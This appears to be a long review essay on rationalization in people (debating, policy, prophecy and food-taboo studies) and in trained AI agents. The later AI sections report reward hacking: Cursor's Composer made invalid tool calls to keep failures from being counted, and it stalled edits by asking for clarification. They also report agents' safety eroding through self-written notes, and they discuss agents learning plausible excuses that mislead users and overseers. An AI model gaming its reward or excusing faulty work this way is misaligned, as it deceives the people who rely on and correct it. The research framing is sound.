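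If the results with monkeys hold up, they count against the claim that people change their preferences only to help them argue or protect their reputations. But they don't clearly support Cushman's account either, because a monkey that picks a sweet without seeing it has no useful instinct or habit about that sweet to learn from. The Harmon-Joneses can explain the result more easily, because an animal that keeps returning to the option it rejected wastes time it could spend eating.

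The change might also come from a basic feature of learning that has no special connection with reasons. According to Hutmacher and colleagues, people show something like motivated reasoning even in simple reinforcement learning tasks, where the options are abstract and unrelated to how they see themselves. Those studies leave open whether the same brain mechanism produces this bias and motivated reasoning, or whether the two developed separately. If the mechanism is the same and monkeys have it too, it could explain why people come to like what they chose, while Mercier and Sperber's theory could explain why they then give reasons for it.

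## Studies of rationalization outside the laboratory

Most of the laboratory experiments measured small changes of opinion, soon after a choice, on topics participants had little reason to care about. Researchers who study politics, religion and food can examine beliefs that matter more to the people who hold them. But they usually have less control outside the laboratory, so it is harder to tell whether people were rationalizing or had a good reason to change their minds.

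### Arguing for a side drawn by lot

University debating competitions avoid much of this difficulty. The organizers announce a motion, such as one regretting that the European Union introduced freedom of movement, and randomly assign each team to argue for or against it. The debaters prepare for 15 minutes, without looking anything up, and then debate for about an hour. For *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions, two of them online. Because sides were assigned at random, a consistent difference between them must come from the assignment.

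Debaters answered questions just before and just after each debate. They estimated the probability that a factual statement was true, such as that more than 35 percent of British people in a 2018 survey thought Europe's passport-free zone had more disadvantages than advantages for their country. They also estimated how likely their side was to win most of the debates on the same motion in other rooms, which depended on the strength of the case rather than their own skill. Accurate answers improved their chance of winning a cash prize. Finally, they divided up to €10 between a neutral charity and one whose work suited one side of the motion.

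| Gap between debaters for and against the motion | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that facts favouring the motion are true | 7.2 points | 5.1 points |
| Probability that supporters of the motion win in other rooms (online competitions) | 6.9 points | 7.9 points |
| Donation to the charity favouring the motion (nine-step scale) | 0.10 steps | 0.20 steps |

After 15 minutes of preparation, debaters on opposite sides already disagreed about the facts. If both sides moved equally, each moved by about three and a half points. The gap in donations before the debate was small enough to be due to chance.

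The standardized effect, averaged over the three measures, was about a fifth of the average in laboratory studies where people had to persuade or negotiate. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that journals may have favoured large effects, and that laboratory researchers may have picked topics that leave plenty of room for bias. The topic mattered here, since the gap in factual beliefs was more than three times the average on a motion about hiring private military companies to fight terrorism.

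The debaters knew that their sides had been assigned by chance, so they could not have learned anything about the motion from the assignment. They had not chosen their side either, which fits the large essay experiment, where students who were told to write changed their opinions as much as those who felt free to refuse. But they had looked for arguments, and on average they came up with almost one more for their own side than for the other. This imbalance statistically accounted for 44 percent of the gap in confidence but only 14 percent of the gap in factual beliefs. Mercier and Sperber's view that people persuade themselves as a by-product of collecting arguments may therefore explain only part of the effect, although a count of arguments is a crude measure of what someone was thinking about.

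### How long the change lasted

An hour of opposing arguments did not clearly bring the two sides' factual beliefs closer together. The gap narrowed by about 2 points, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a narrowing of 6 points to a widening of nearly 2. The debate may have removed much of the gap or none of it, though some disagreement certainly remained.

Debaters had listened to each other. At the online competitions, the number of arguments they could think of for the other side rose from 2.8 to 3.5. Political disagreement about the facts also shrank. Before the debates, debaters whose own politics matched the motion were 4.6 points more inclined to believe the facts that favoured it, and afterwards only 1.4 points. Many had just argued against their own politics, so the debate had not reinforced that disagreement. People may find it easier to learn from a debate when the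 opinions in question are not ones they are defending in it.

On the second day of the online competitions, the researchers repeated the factual questions they had asked at the start. The effect was still about 80 percent as large as it had been right after the debates, although everyone had since debated at least one other motion. Believing her own case might help a debater who is about to speak, but by the next day she no longer needs the belief. The Harmon-Joneses, like von Hippel and Trivers, could explain why she adopts it, but to explain why she keeps it, they would have to add that people don't automatically return to their old opinions once the need has passed.

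In 2018, Thomas Strandberg and colleagues applied the choice-blindness method to a political survey, secretly reversing some of the participants' answers and then showing them the altered form. Participants corrected only about half of the changes. When they answered the same questions a week later, their opinions had moved towards the false answers, and considerably further if the researchers had asked them to argue for those answers. The result held in two experiments, with 140 and 232 people. This is some of the best evidence that giving reasons helps a change of opinion last, but a week is short compared with how long people hold their political views.

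### Paying for a false belief

Competitive debaters care about winning, but they lose little by misjudging a statistic. At the online competitions, Schwardmann and colleagues randomly varied the prize for accuracy between €5 and €50. The larger prize had no detectable effect on factual beliefs. The gap in confidence fell from 9 points to 5, but this could easily have been chance. Even with €50 on offer, debaters lost only about €2 on average compared with the adjudicators, who answered the same questions but had no side to defend. The experiment therefore doesn't show what people would do if a mistake cost them a lot of money.

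Experience helped with factual beliefs, where the gap was 10 points among debaters with less than the typical number of years in debating and 4 points among the rest. The gap in confidence was about the same for both groups. The adjudicators, most of them debaters themselves, predicted the bias well and even overestimated its effect on factual beliefs, so knowing about the bias evidently does not prevent it.

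The researchers also looked for a benefit of believing one's side. Debaters whose beliefs at the start of the competition happened to suit the side they later had to argue for received slightly higher scores, but the relationship was not statistically significant. Since these debaters already believed their case, the result shows at most that sincerity helps, which is only one step in von Hippel and Trivers's argument.

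Some people risk much larger sums on what they tell customers. Schwardmann and colleagues cite research showing that financial advisers put their own money into the underperforming funds they earn commissions for selling. Around the 2007–8 financial crisis, sales staff at mortgage providers did worse with their own property investments than people with no special knowledge of housing. These mistakes were costly, so the people who made them probably believed what they told their customers. But they were not randomly assigned to their jobs, and someone who already thinks that house prices will keep rising may be more willing to sell mortgages.

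Research by David Huffman, Collin Raymond and Julia Shvets comes closer to showing how such beliefs survive. They found that managers misremember feedback on their past performance in ways that keep them overconfident. Bénabou and Tirole's student similarly forgets some of the bad news she receives. The finding does not settle whether the managers work harder as a result, as the student does.

### New laws and a new president

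People also have to come to terms with decisions that others make for them. Laurin (2018), in *Inaugurating Rationalization*, surveyed people shortly before and after such a decision took effect. Everyone could anticipate the change, so its arrival should have given them little new information.

The first two studies concerned local bans. In San Francisco, people surveyed on the Tuesday after a ban on selling plastic water bottles viewed it more favourably than those surveyed the Tuesday before. In Ontario, 248 smokers reported how much of their smoking they did in various places. Those asked again after the province banned smoking in parks and on restaurant patios said they had done less of their smoking there than they had first reported. Those asked again just before the ban did not change their estimates. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies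 as Soon as They Take Effect*, the smokers may have adjusted their answers to make the law seem less burdensome.

The third study followed 621 Americans through Donald Trump's first inauguration. They gave their opinion of his presidency three times: in December 2016, in the week before he took office, and within three days afterwards. Their attitudes became more positive once he was president, even among those who had preferred another candidate or thought he had performed badly at the ceremony. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* adds that the shift did not depend on whether people said they had recently learned something that changed their opinion of him.

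Each study has a weakness. The San Francisco surveys compared different people, who may have had different reasons for responding. Smokers might not have wanted to admit how often they used to smoke in places where it was now illegal. The inauguration study followed the same people over time, but it had no comparison group because the whole country lived through the event at once. Its last survey came within three days of the inauguration, too soon to show whether the new attitudes lasted.

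The results are hard to explain as learning in Cushman's sense. Someone might take the adoption of a law as a sign that it is a good idea, but she could do so when it passes rather than when it takes effect. Most of these people also hadn't done anything they needed to justify to others. Laurin thinks they were protecting themselves from an unpleasant reality they could no longer avoid and, like Quilty-Dunn, writes of a "psychological immune system". An earlier laboratory paper, *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, supports this. When participants learned that a restriction on their freedom was certain to come into force, they viewed it more favourably and cared less about the freedom they would lose. They did the opposite when the restriction was not certain.

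*Psychological reactance to system-level policies before and after their implementation* (2025), a much larger investigation, confirms that opposition fades but explains it differently. It draws on survey data from 49,674 people and six experiments with 4,629 more. People reacted more angrily to policies such as car bans and vaccine mandates when these were planned than when they were already in place. Before a policy starts, people think mostly about what they personally will lose, and these losses become less prominent once it is in force. On this account, people may be correcting their initial pessimism rather than deceiving themselves. The two explanations overlap, though, because turning one's attention away from a loss is also a way of playing it down. Researchers could separate them by comparing people's estimates of their losses with what they actually lost. Correcting pessimism should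 make the estimates more accurate, while rationalizing would make them too low.

### Eating animals

Many people enjoy meat but dislike the thought of animals suffering, so eating meat gives them something to justify. The beef jerky and cashew experiment that Quilty-Dunn describes, published by Steve Loughnan and colleagues in 2010, also measured moral attitudes. Eating the beef made people feel less obliged to care about animals in general and lowered the moral status they gave to a cow. It affected what they thought a cow could feel only indirectly, so the experiment is better evidence that their values changed than that their beliefs about animal minds did.

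In 2012, Brock Bastian and colleagues found that people attributed less of a mind to food animals when they expected to eat meat soon, and that this reduced their discomfort. This is advance rationalization, since they had not yet eaten the meat. It resembles Dana's excuses more than the gambler's confidence in her horse, because it makes it easier for people to do something they already want to do.

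It is more surprising that the men became more committed to meat after watching footage of animal suffering, since the footage gave them a reason to eat less of it. They may have been defending a habit, or they may have resented seemingly being told what to eat, as people resent a law that is not yet certain to take effect. Neither explanation suggests that they learned anything useful from their habit. Researchers would need to record what the same people eat over the following months to find out whether such attitudes protect a real commitment.

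### The prophecy that failed

Levy's example of cult members who became more devoted after the world failed to end comes from *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, believed that extraterrestrials had sent her messages warning of a great flood on 21 December 1954 and promising that flying saucers would rescue her followers before it. One follower, a physician named Charles Laughead, lost his job for promoting her teachings. The psychologists and several paid observers joined the group by pretending to be believers.

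No saucers came, and early on the 21st Martin announced a new message that God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light. According to the book, followers who had been turning reporters away now contacted the press themselves and tried harder than ever to win converts. Festinger and his co-authors concluded that people who have given up a great deal for a belief and have others to support them will hold it more firmly after events prove it wrong.

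Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, compares the book with the researchers' notes, which had been sealed in Festinger's archive. The notes show that the group was recruiting well before the prophecy failed. Laughead had sent announcements to magazines, and he and others had worked hard to convince five visiting teenagers that they were among the elect. The book also treats similar events differently. Martin spent over an hour explaining her ideas to a cemetery salesman in early December and did the same for an air force sergeant on 18 December, but the book places the first conversation in a period with little recruiting and presents the second as an example of vigorous recruiting.

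The researchers also influenced the events they were observing. Martin's followers thought that Riecken had a special spiritual role, and he encouraged this belief. On the night the prophecy failed, he scoffed at Martin's first attempt to explain the failure and walked out. Laughead followed him, and Riecken asked for help with his doubts. Laughead replied that he himself had "cut every bridge" and could not "afford to doubt". Riecken then went back inside and declared that his doubts were gone. Martin wrote the message about the flood only after this declaration.

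The group soon broke up. Martin told the editor of a UFO magazine that she had not really expected the saucers to pick her up physically. Kelly found no mention of the prophecy or the new message in 24 later volumes of her teachings. Kelly concludes that the book's main claims are false and that its authors knew this.

Kelly's evidence about the recruiting and the interference is strong. It is less clear whether the believers simply gave up. He counts Martin's remark to the editor as a retraction, but she may also have been rationalizing, revising what she had expected to fit what happened. Laughead suggested to the same magazine that perhaps their spirits had been lifted. Both of them may just have been trying to save face.

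In The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the historian Aaron Gulyas objects that Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to their wider beliefs about UFOs. Kelly holds that only belief in the failed prophecy should count, since the wider beliefs were common in their circle and did not depend on the prophecy. *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation* (Melton, 1985) opens with a message that Martin passed on some thirty years later, again warning of raging floods, so she evidently still believed in the idea after dropping the date.

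Other groups have mostly not behaved as Festinger predicted. According to Kelly, a Pentecostal group whose prophecy failed did not recruit more, a Baha'i group lost members and enthusiasm, and Jehovah's Witnesses recruited less after their predictions failed. Melton argued that failed prophecies seldom destroy religious groups, but groups that last are easier for historians to find, and Kelly replies that two of Melton's five examples of survival fell apart immediately.

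The case therefore no longer supports the claim that a failed prophecy makes believers more devoted. It still illustrates how someone who has given up his job and reputation may argue himself out of doubt, though Laughead did so at a researcher's prompting. The loss of this evidence slightly helps the adaptive accounts, because Levy used the case to show how much harm rationalization can do. If most believers abandon a prophecy within weeks of its failure, the harm is smaller than the book suggested.

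### What the Fijian mothers knew

In 2010, the anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Natalie Henrich estimated that the Fijian food taboos Cushman uses as an example reduce a woman's chance of fish poisoning by 30 percent during pregnancy and by 60 percent while breastfeeding. They also found some taboos that protect nobody, so a woman who rationalized every custom she followed would pick up a few false beliefs along with the true ones.

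The interviews that Dahl and Waltzer cite don't show whether the mothers inferred the danger from their own avoidance or heard about it from their elders. Hearing about it seems at least as likely, because the Henrichs found that women learn the taboos from their families and respected people in the community.

A woman who follows the taboos avoids poisoning regardless of what she believes about the fish, so the custom's usefulness does not show that rationalization has a function. To test whether it does, researchers could interview young women before and during their first pregnancy, and record what anyone had told them about the food in between. If some women came to believe the fish was dangerous only after they had begun to avoid it, without anyone explaining the danger to them, and were then more careful about what they fed to others, Cushman would have the evidence his example still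 lacks.

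## The argument that trained AI agents would face the same pressures

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a language model, that pursues a goal by taking many steps on its own, such as reading files, editing them and running tests. Developers often train agents with reward, which also shapes human habits. The argument that agents face the same pressures as people starts from this similarity and from a theory about how reward affects values.

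### Many influences instead of one goal

In 2022 the AI researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory, which they first applied to people. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the research centre where Turner then worked, illustrates the theory with a friend's smile. Seeing the smile is rewarding, so a person's brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to visit the friend or tell a joke. Over time she develops an inclination towards friendship, which certain situations trigger. Pope and Turner call such an inclination a shard, and think human values consist of many shards rather than one overall goal.

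Turner makes a similar argument about machines in *Reward is not the optimization target*. Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led up to it, such as a rule for grabbing any rubbish in view. Even if the robot later works out that the button controls its training, it won't necessarily want someone to press it, because the training strengthened its rules about rubbish.

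An agent with many such influences has to reconcile them when they conflict. Suppose training has given a coding agent a tendency to do what the user asks and a separate tendency to leave other people's files alone. A request to free up disk space triggers both, and whatever the agent does, it acts against one of them. If it then explains itself, it has to say why that tendency didn't apply, perhaps because the files were only temporary or because the user did not mean all of them. Training can also conflict with instructions. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (Howe and Carroll, 2025) found that models in this situation justify the behaviour that training had rewarded.

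Some influences on behavior are more like reflexes than goals. A woman who recoils from a snake can treat her reaction as a nuisance to overcome or as a sign that she wants to keep away from snakes, and this choice will affect her plans. An agent that had to plan around its own trained reactions would face the same choice. Turning a reaction into a desire is one form of what Cushman calls rationalization, so his account could apply to the agents that shard theory describes.

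Some experimental support comes from a small neural network trained to find cheese near the top-right corner of mazes. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examined about 5,000 new mazes in which the network had to choose between the cheese and that corner. Always guessing that it would reach the cheese was right 71.4 percent of the time, while a statistical model that used three features of the maze was right 82.4 percent. The network therefore seems to pursue different goals in different mazes, and not at random. But one goal with a more complicated description could fit the same choices, and the network produces no explanations of its behavior, so the experiment supports only the first step of the argument.

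Turner has also used shard theory to explain rationalization. In his example, Alice, an atheist, is dating a religious man called Rick. Reward has given her inclinations to please him, and it would please him if she converted. Her other values would lead her to reject a plan to convert for his sake, so she never considers it openly. Instead she finds harmless reasons to go to his church: it is respectful, and she can always leave if she feels her mind changing. In time she converts. One critic asked how this could work, since all her inclinations draw on the same knowledge of the world, and her atheism should lead her to reject the real plan as soon as her affection makes it attractive. Turner admits being unsure how one part of a mind would keep the others from noticing such a plan.

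Critics also dispute shard theory more broadly. Pope and Turner did not define a shard precisely or offer a way to find one in a network. Political attitudes and many other values are partly heritable, which is harder to explain if human values come mainly from each person's history of reward, though this matters less for machines. Other critics expect training to remove the conflicts between shards. They argue that as developers train agents on a wider range of tasks, fewer stand-ins for reward work on all of them, so training should favour agents that pursue reward itself. Shard theorists expect the shards that can plan strategically to take over from the rest. A very capable agent might therefore have few conflicts left, but the values it kept would depend on how it had settled earlier ones.

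### Learning from habit

Rationalization can serve the function Cushman proposes only if an agent has at least two decision processes that hold different information and that training has shaped towards related ends. The processes need different information because otherwise neither could learn from the other, and they need related ends because otherwise what they learned could do harm.

A language model can choose actions by more than one process, even though a single network produces both its reasoning and its actions, because it can act with or without reasoning first. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, trained a language model to play Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft. At each step the model could write a new plan or continue with the old one. When the researchers increased the penalty for planning, the model planned less without playing much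 worse. They suggest that it had begun to absorb the planning into its weights, the numbers that determine how a network responds. If so, it had a skill that it no longer put into words, which is the situation in which Cushman thinks people can learn from their habits.

Paglieri and colleagues also found that reasons can help a model learn. Before using reward, they trained the model to imitate 1,024 games played by a larger one. One version of the data included the larger model's plans, and the other had the same actions without them. The model that saw the plans made more progress, perhaps because they made the actions easier to predict. The larger model had written its plans before acting, so they were not rationalizations. Researchers could test Cushman's idea by replacing the plans with explanations that a model inferred afterwards from the actions alone, and checking whether these helped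 as much.

It is harder to say whether an agent's habits and its reasoning serve related ends. Developers first train language models to predict text by many authors with many purposes, then reward them for doing particular tasks well. A habit from the first stage may reflect something useful, such as how careful programmers organize their files, or it may reflect a common mistake. An agent would need metacontrol to know which habits to trust. Where developers can score the results of an agent's plans, they can improve its reasoning without having it infer anything from its habits.

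### Rewards that depend on approval

The social accounts require an audience whose approval affects the agent's reward. Some training has no such audience. When a program checks the answer to a mathematics problem, for example, a persuasive explanation earns no extra reward. But some training does depend on how people react. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the software company Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on its customers' responses. In a cycle that takes about five hours, the company releases a version, converts users' reactions into reward, adjusts the weights and tests the result before releasing it. In one comparison, the model's edits survived in users' code 2.28 percent more often after such training, and users sent dissatisfied replies 3.13 percent less often.

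Users complain when work looks bad to them, so a plausible explanation of poor work might prevent a complaint. Suppose users complain about 40 percent of faulty edits that come without an explanation and 25 percent of those that come with a plausible one. An agent that always supplies a plausible explanation will earn more reward without writing better code. The pressure is weaker if the reward also penalizes faults that users discover later, for example by tracking whether they keep the edit.

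This would make agents persuasive, but they could produce such explanations without relying on them. Von Hippel and Trivers think people deceive themselves because listeners can spot liars. Overseers who read an agent's chain of thought are well placed to spot lies, since they can see reasoning that a human liar would keep private. If training penalized agents whenever their reasoning revealed that they were making an excuse, an agent would do better to reason as though the excuse were true. The agent might then act on the excuse, whether or not we call that belief.

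Altay and Mercier's idea that reasons work as promises applies only if the audience meets the same agent again and remembers what it said. An agent that starts every conversation afresh has no reputation of its own to protect, although its developer does.

### Sticking to plans

The Harmon-Joneses' account requires tasks long enough for an agent to waver, and either a cost to reconsidering or a conflict between its present and later choices. Many agents already work on long tasks, and Paglieri and colleagues express the cost of planning as a sum:

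cost of planning = cost of computation + cost of delay + cost of instability

Instability is the harm an agent does by changing its plans too often, such as by switching back and forth between subgoals. It is worst when the agent plans often and badly. The agent should make a new plan only when it expects the improvement to outweigh all the drawbacks of replanning. Bratman gave the theatregoer much the same rule.

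Researchers varied how often a language model planned while it played the game Crafter and while it explored a network of points that it could only partly see. It did best in both tasks when it planned at intermediate intervals. In the second task, the version that planned before every step retraced its path most often, so wavering can evidently harm a machine's performance as well as a person's.

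However, the remedy did not involve false beliefs. Telling models to plan only when necessary did not work reliably, because they tended to plan either always or never. A small model learned when to replan by training on examples of varied planning and then with reward. It slightly outscored a model almost nine times its size without this training, while generating 85 percent less text. According to another language model's assessment, the reward stage raised the share of plans the small model completed from 16 to 20 percent, and the share it dropped in response to changed circumstances from 35 to 41 percent. Inflated confidence might have helped the model complete more plans, but it would have made the model less likely to drop them when circumstances changed. The training resembles Bratman's suggestion that designers build a good policy for reconsidering plans into an artificial planner.

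The usual form of reward also doesn't create the conflict that troubled Bénabou and Tirole's student. Reinforcement learning normally discounts future reward by a constant factor per step. Suppose the factor is 0.9, and a project requires 6 units of effort one step from now and brings a benefit of 8 one step later. Beforehand, the project is worth 0.81 × 8 − 0.9 × 6 = 1.08. When the effort is due, it is worth 0.9 × 8 − 6 = 1.2. Both values are positive, so the agent carries out its plan. Moving one step closer multiplies the values of the effort and the benefit by the same factor, so a project never stops looking worthwhile merely because the effort is now immediate. An agent could still conflict with its later self in other ways, for instance by imitating the procrastination that people describe in its training text.

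### Motivated reasoning without a benefit

The adaptive accounts explain rationalization by what an agent gains from it. In *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander proposes an explanation that requires no gain. If lions maul a woman on a trip to lion country, she should become less inclined to plan such trips. Alexander thinks much of the brain learns this way. But seeing a lion is also unpleasant, and if her visual system learned from that the same way, she would stop recognizing lions and one would kill her. The parts of the brain that work out what is there must therefore learn differently.

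Reward can interfere with activities that are partly actions and partly ways of finding things out. Someone who glimpses something large and yellow has to turn her head to see what it is, and a few nasty surprises could teach her not to. Most people would turn their heads anyway, but many who suspect that they are behind on their taxes avoid opening the file that would tell them. Alexander speculates that the brain handles such unfamiliar matters partly with systems that reward can train. If it used only those systems, a person could train herself to believe that her taxes were done, and no letter from the tax office would change her mind. If those systems did even 5 percent of the processing, she might learn not to look. Politics gives her more opportunities for motivated reasoning, because she also decides which sources to read and how much weight to give each awkward fact.

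On this view, motivated reasoning is a side effect of learning and can persist even if it helps nobody. Alexander also considers the possibility that natural selection favored this side effect because it keeps people happy, conformist and politically astute, which would make it an adaptation.

A reader quoted in Alexander's *Highlights From The Comments On Motivated Reasoning And Reinforcement Learning* objects that the brain learns to predict how good or bad situations are and then acts to reach better ones. On this view, seeing a lion teaches the woman that she is in a bad place rather than punishing her for looking. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, in *Valence & Beliefs*, agrees that the brain has effective protections against wishful thinking. People don't spend all day reopening their wallets in the hope of finding them full of cash. But he thinks desires can influence beliefs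 through people's control over their attention and movements, which is close to Alexander's point about turning one's head.

Language models may be more exposed to this problem than brains. A model generates its chain of thought in the same way as its answer, so training that rewards the answer usually strengthens the reasoning before it too. If a one-sided argument reliably leads to a rewarded answer, the model will learn to argue one-sidedly, even if this makes it no better at learning, persuading or finishing tasks. Some newer methods are designed to credit each step separately, but this would help only if they distinguished good steps from those that merely lead to a rewarded answer.

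Cursor had a problem similar to the tax example when training its model Composer. Composer often has to call tools, for instance to read a file, and Cursor at first discarded any training example with an invalid call. The model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded attempts didn't count against it. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Nothing suggests that the model came to believe anything false, but it had learned through reward to keep bad results from being counted.

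### How an explanation can change later behaviour

Giving bad reasons changes an agent's values only if those reasons affect what it does next. The agent acts, explains the action, and lets the explanation guide later actions, which it then has to explain too. An explanation can influence later actions through the text of the current task, stored memory, or training.

A language model produces each word based on the text before it. If it has written that the files it deleted were only temporary, it is more likely to treat similar files as temporary for the rest of the task. This influence ends with the task unless the text is saved.

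Many agents save notes about past tasks and retrieve them later. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a customer service agent that learns from its records that refunds go with good feedback, and starts offering refunds nobody asked for. In one of the paper's experiments, a coding agent worked on programming problems for three rounds and summarized its strategies. It had refused 99.4 percent of requests for harmful code beforehand, but refused 54.4 percent when given the summaries. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6 to 20.6 percent.

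The underlying model had not changed, so deleting the summaries should restore the agent's earlier behaviour. The experiment shows that notes can have a large effect, but not that the agent had acquired new values or persuaded itself of anything. Advice on how to get code working may have distracted it from considering whether to write the code.

Only training changes the weights. According to *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026), developers often leave a model's weights unchanged for months after release, so this route is unavailable while people are using it. But models increasingly learn from their own outputs. *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) describes a fast-growing group of methods in which one model serves as both teacher and student. The teacher sees extra information, such as a verified solution, and the student learns to respond as the teacher would.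 *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes another method, which rewards a model for giving the answer that most of its own attempts reach. Composer also learns from its own conversations, although its reward comes from users.

Changes to the weights are harder to trace and undo than written notes. An operator can find a note about refunds and delete it. But if the company has since trained the agent on a thousand conversations in which it followed the note, deleting the note will not remove what the agent learned from them.

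Shao and colleagues trained two models for 200 steps on coding tasks the models set themselves, testing them every 10 steps. The models' responses to harmful requests became steadily less safe. Yet *Continual Learning in Transition* also covers a method in which a model rewrites its training material in its own words before learning from it, which helps preserve its general abilities and safety training. Learning from its own outputs can therefore protect or erode a model's earlier values, depending on which outputs the training selects.

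### When the loop corrects an error and when it entrenches one

Suppose a shop's agent refunds a customer whose parcel is late, gets a good rating, and notes that late parcels call for refunds. A refund satisfies 95 percent of such customers, and a free replacement 90 percent. A satisfied customer is worth $30 to the shop, while a refund costs it $20 and a replacement $8. On average, the shop gains 0.95 × 30 − 20 = $8.50 from a refund and 0.90 × 30 − 8 = $19 from a replacement, so the note is bad advice.

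If the agent sees only ratings, it will never find this out, because refunds do get better ratings. If it sees the shop's profits and still sends a replacement now and then, it will discover its mistake and correct the note. But if it trusts the note so completely that it refunds everyone, it will never learn what a replacement would have earned, even if it sees the profits. To correct a bad explanation, an agent needs feedback on what matters and has to keep trying some of the actions the explanation discourages.

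Training by majority vote can also make a model better or worse. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one 60 percent of the time. If it answers five times independently, the right answer wins the vote about 68 percent of the time, so training tends to improve the model. If the model is right only 40 percent of the time, the wrong answer wins about 68 percent of the votes, and training tends to make the model worse. In both cases the model becomes more confident in the answer it already favored.

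Developers can give less weight to what a model teaches itself where the model is uncertain, as one method in *Continual Learning in Transition* does. This simple form of metacontrol helps with mistakes the model is unsure about, but not with those it makes confidently.

Feedback from outside the model does not always prevent drift either. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it was not penalized for code it did not write, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Asking is often the right thing to do, so someone reading a single conversation would have had little reason to object. But nothing in the reward counteracted the habit, and the model would have edited less and less. Jackson and colleagues noticed because they were monitoring how often it made edits, and they changed the reward.

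### How machines differ from people

Language models have no evolved discomfort at inconsistency, so a model that contradicts itself might not try to explain the contradiction away. But reward could make a model rationalize anyway, and models also learn from a lot of writing in which people justify themselves.

Developers choose what to reward, unlike natural selection, where nobody chooses which traits are favoured. They could reward an agent for admitting that it has no good reason for what it did, provided they could tell when the admission was true. They can also change the reward when something goes wrong, as Cursor did. But the rewards they choose can still produce behaviour they did not intend, as happened with both of the behaviours Cursor had to correct.

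Developers can also copy and reset agents. They can keep an old version of a model and ask the old and new versions the same questions, whereas a person who has talked herself into an opinion can't consult her earlier self. A reset erases any commitment that exists only in text or memory. However, a mistake in the weights affects every copy at once, while a person's rationalizations spread only if she persuades others to adopt them.

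Agents also leave records, so researchers can look up what an agent wrote and when. With Dana, it can be hard to establish whether she made up her mind before or after she thought of her excuse. Researchers can also delete an agent's explanation and rerun the rest of the task to see whether the agent does better or worse without it. Nobody can do this with people, and it would test fairly directly the benefits that Cushman and his rivals propose. However, the text an agent writes may still leave out whatever produced its decision.

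### Reflection or drift

Value revision can be a healthy form of reflection. An agent with conflicting influences can't follow all of them, and explaining its actions may help it find out which ones it has reason to keep. Philosophers who seek reflective equilibrium do something similar, and people sometimes set out to change their own values, as when someone gets help with her anger. Developers are unlikely to give an agent exactly the right values on the first try, and an agent that never revised its values would keep their mistakes.

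The same process can also be drift that nobody notices. Each explanation allows a small exception, the next one takes that exception for granted, and no single step looks like a change of values. Alice becomes religious without ever deciding to. We can't tell reflection from drift by asking whether she approves afterwards, since she will probably be glad she converted. Asking whether she would have approved beforehand is too strict, because people often learn things they would have rejected at the start.

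Schwitzgebel and Ellis suggest asking whether Dana would have found her excuses inadequate if she had not wanted the money. We can only guess the answer for a person, but developers could show an agent's reasons to a copy they had saved before the change, along with any evidence the agent had gathered since. If the copy accepted the reasons, the agent would be more likely to have learned something, but if only the later version found them convincing, drift would be the better explanation. The copy might share the bias that led to the action and so accept a bad excuse too, so developers would also need to check the reasons against evidence that neither version had produced.

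## Experiments on rationalization in language models

A language model may defend a bad answer for at least three reasons. It may be imitating people, who often justify themselves in the text it learned from. Training may have reinforced this kind of reasoning because it led to answers that scored well. Or the model's values may have changed, so that in later tasks it will also favour answers it would once have rejected.

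These explanations make different predictions. If the model is imitating people, it should reason this way even before any training with reward, and its excuses should vary with the kind of person it is portraying. If reward is responsible, the tendency should grow during training and depend on what the training rewarded. If the model's values have changed, the change should carry over into new conversations, so it has to be in stored notes or in the weights, not just in the text of the current task. More than one explanation can be true, for example if reward strengthens a habit the model first picked up from human writing.

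### Reasoning backwards from a known answer

Cushman's theory requires that an agent can learn something useful by working out reasons for a conclusion it reached in some other way. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) showed that a language model can learn from reasons it constructs backwards from a conclusion, at least when someone has already checked the conclusion. The researchers used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, and questions with known answers. Prompted with a few worked examples, the model wrote out its reasoning for each question and then answered. The researchers kept only the reasoning that led to a right answer, trained the original model on it, and repeated the process with the improved model.

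This loop eventually stalls, because the model learns nothing from the questions it gets wrong. For those questions, the researchers gave the model the right answer and had it write reasoning that led to it. They then removed the answer from the question and trained the model on the reasoning as if it had been written without seeing the answer. They called this step "rationalization".

The backward step raised accuracy from 68.8 to 72.5 percent on a test of 1,221 five-option commonsense questions, or about 45 more correct answers. It also helped the model learn addition faster. After one round of training, accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1 percent to 32 percent, and the model could learn sums of several lengths at once instead of mastering the short ones first. On school maths problems, the step raised accuracy only from 10.1 to 10.7 percent. The model could rarely construct a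 solution to these problems even when given the answer, so backward reasoning covered only 0.5 percent of the training problems, compared with 8.5 percent of the commonsense questions.

Unlike the bat-and-ball studies, this experiment tested whether the reasons helped with later problems. They seem to have helped, though some of the gain may have come from having more training examples. GPT-J learned from an answer key that people had written, whereas in Cushman's theory the woman who recoils from a snake has only her own instinct to go on.

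An answer key doesn't guarantee good reasoning. Some of GPT-J's explanations just asserted that the right option had whatever property the question asked for. A model can also reach the right answer by luck. Suppose it can work out 40 percent of the questions and guesses the rest. With five options, it will guess right on a fifth of the remaining 60 percent, or 12 percent of all questions, so about 23 percent of its right answers (12 out of 52) will come with bad reasoning. With two options, the figure is 43 percent (30 out of 70). Zelikman and colleagues warn that yes-or-no questions produce many poor explanations for this reason.

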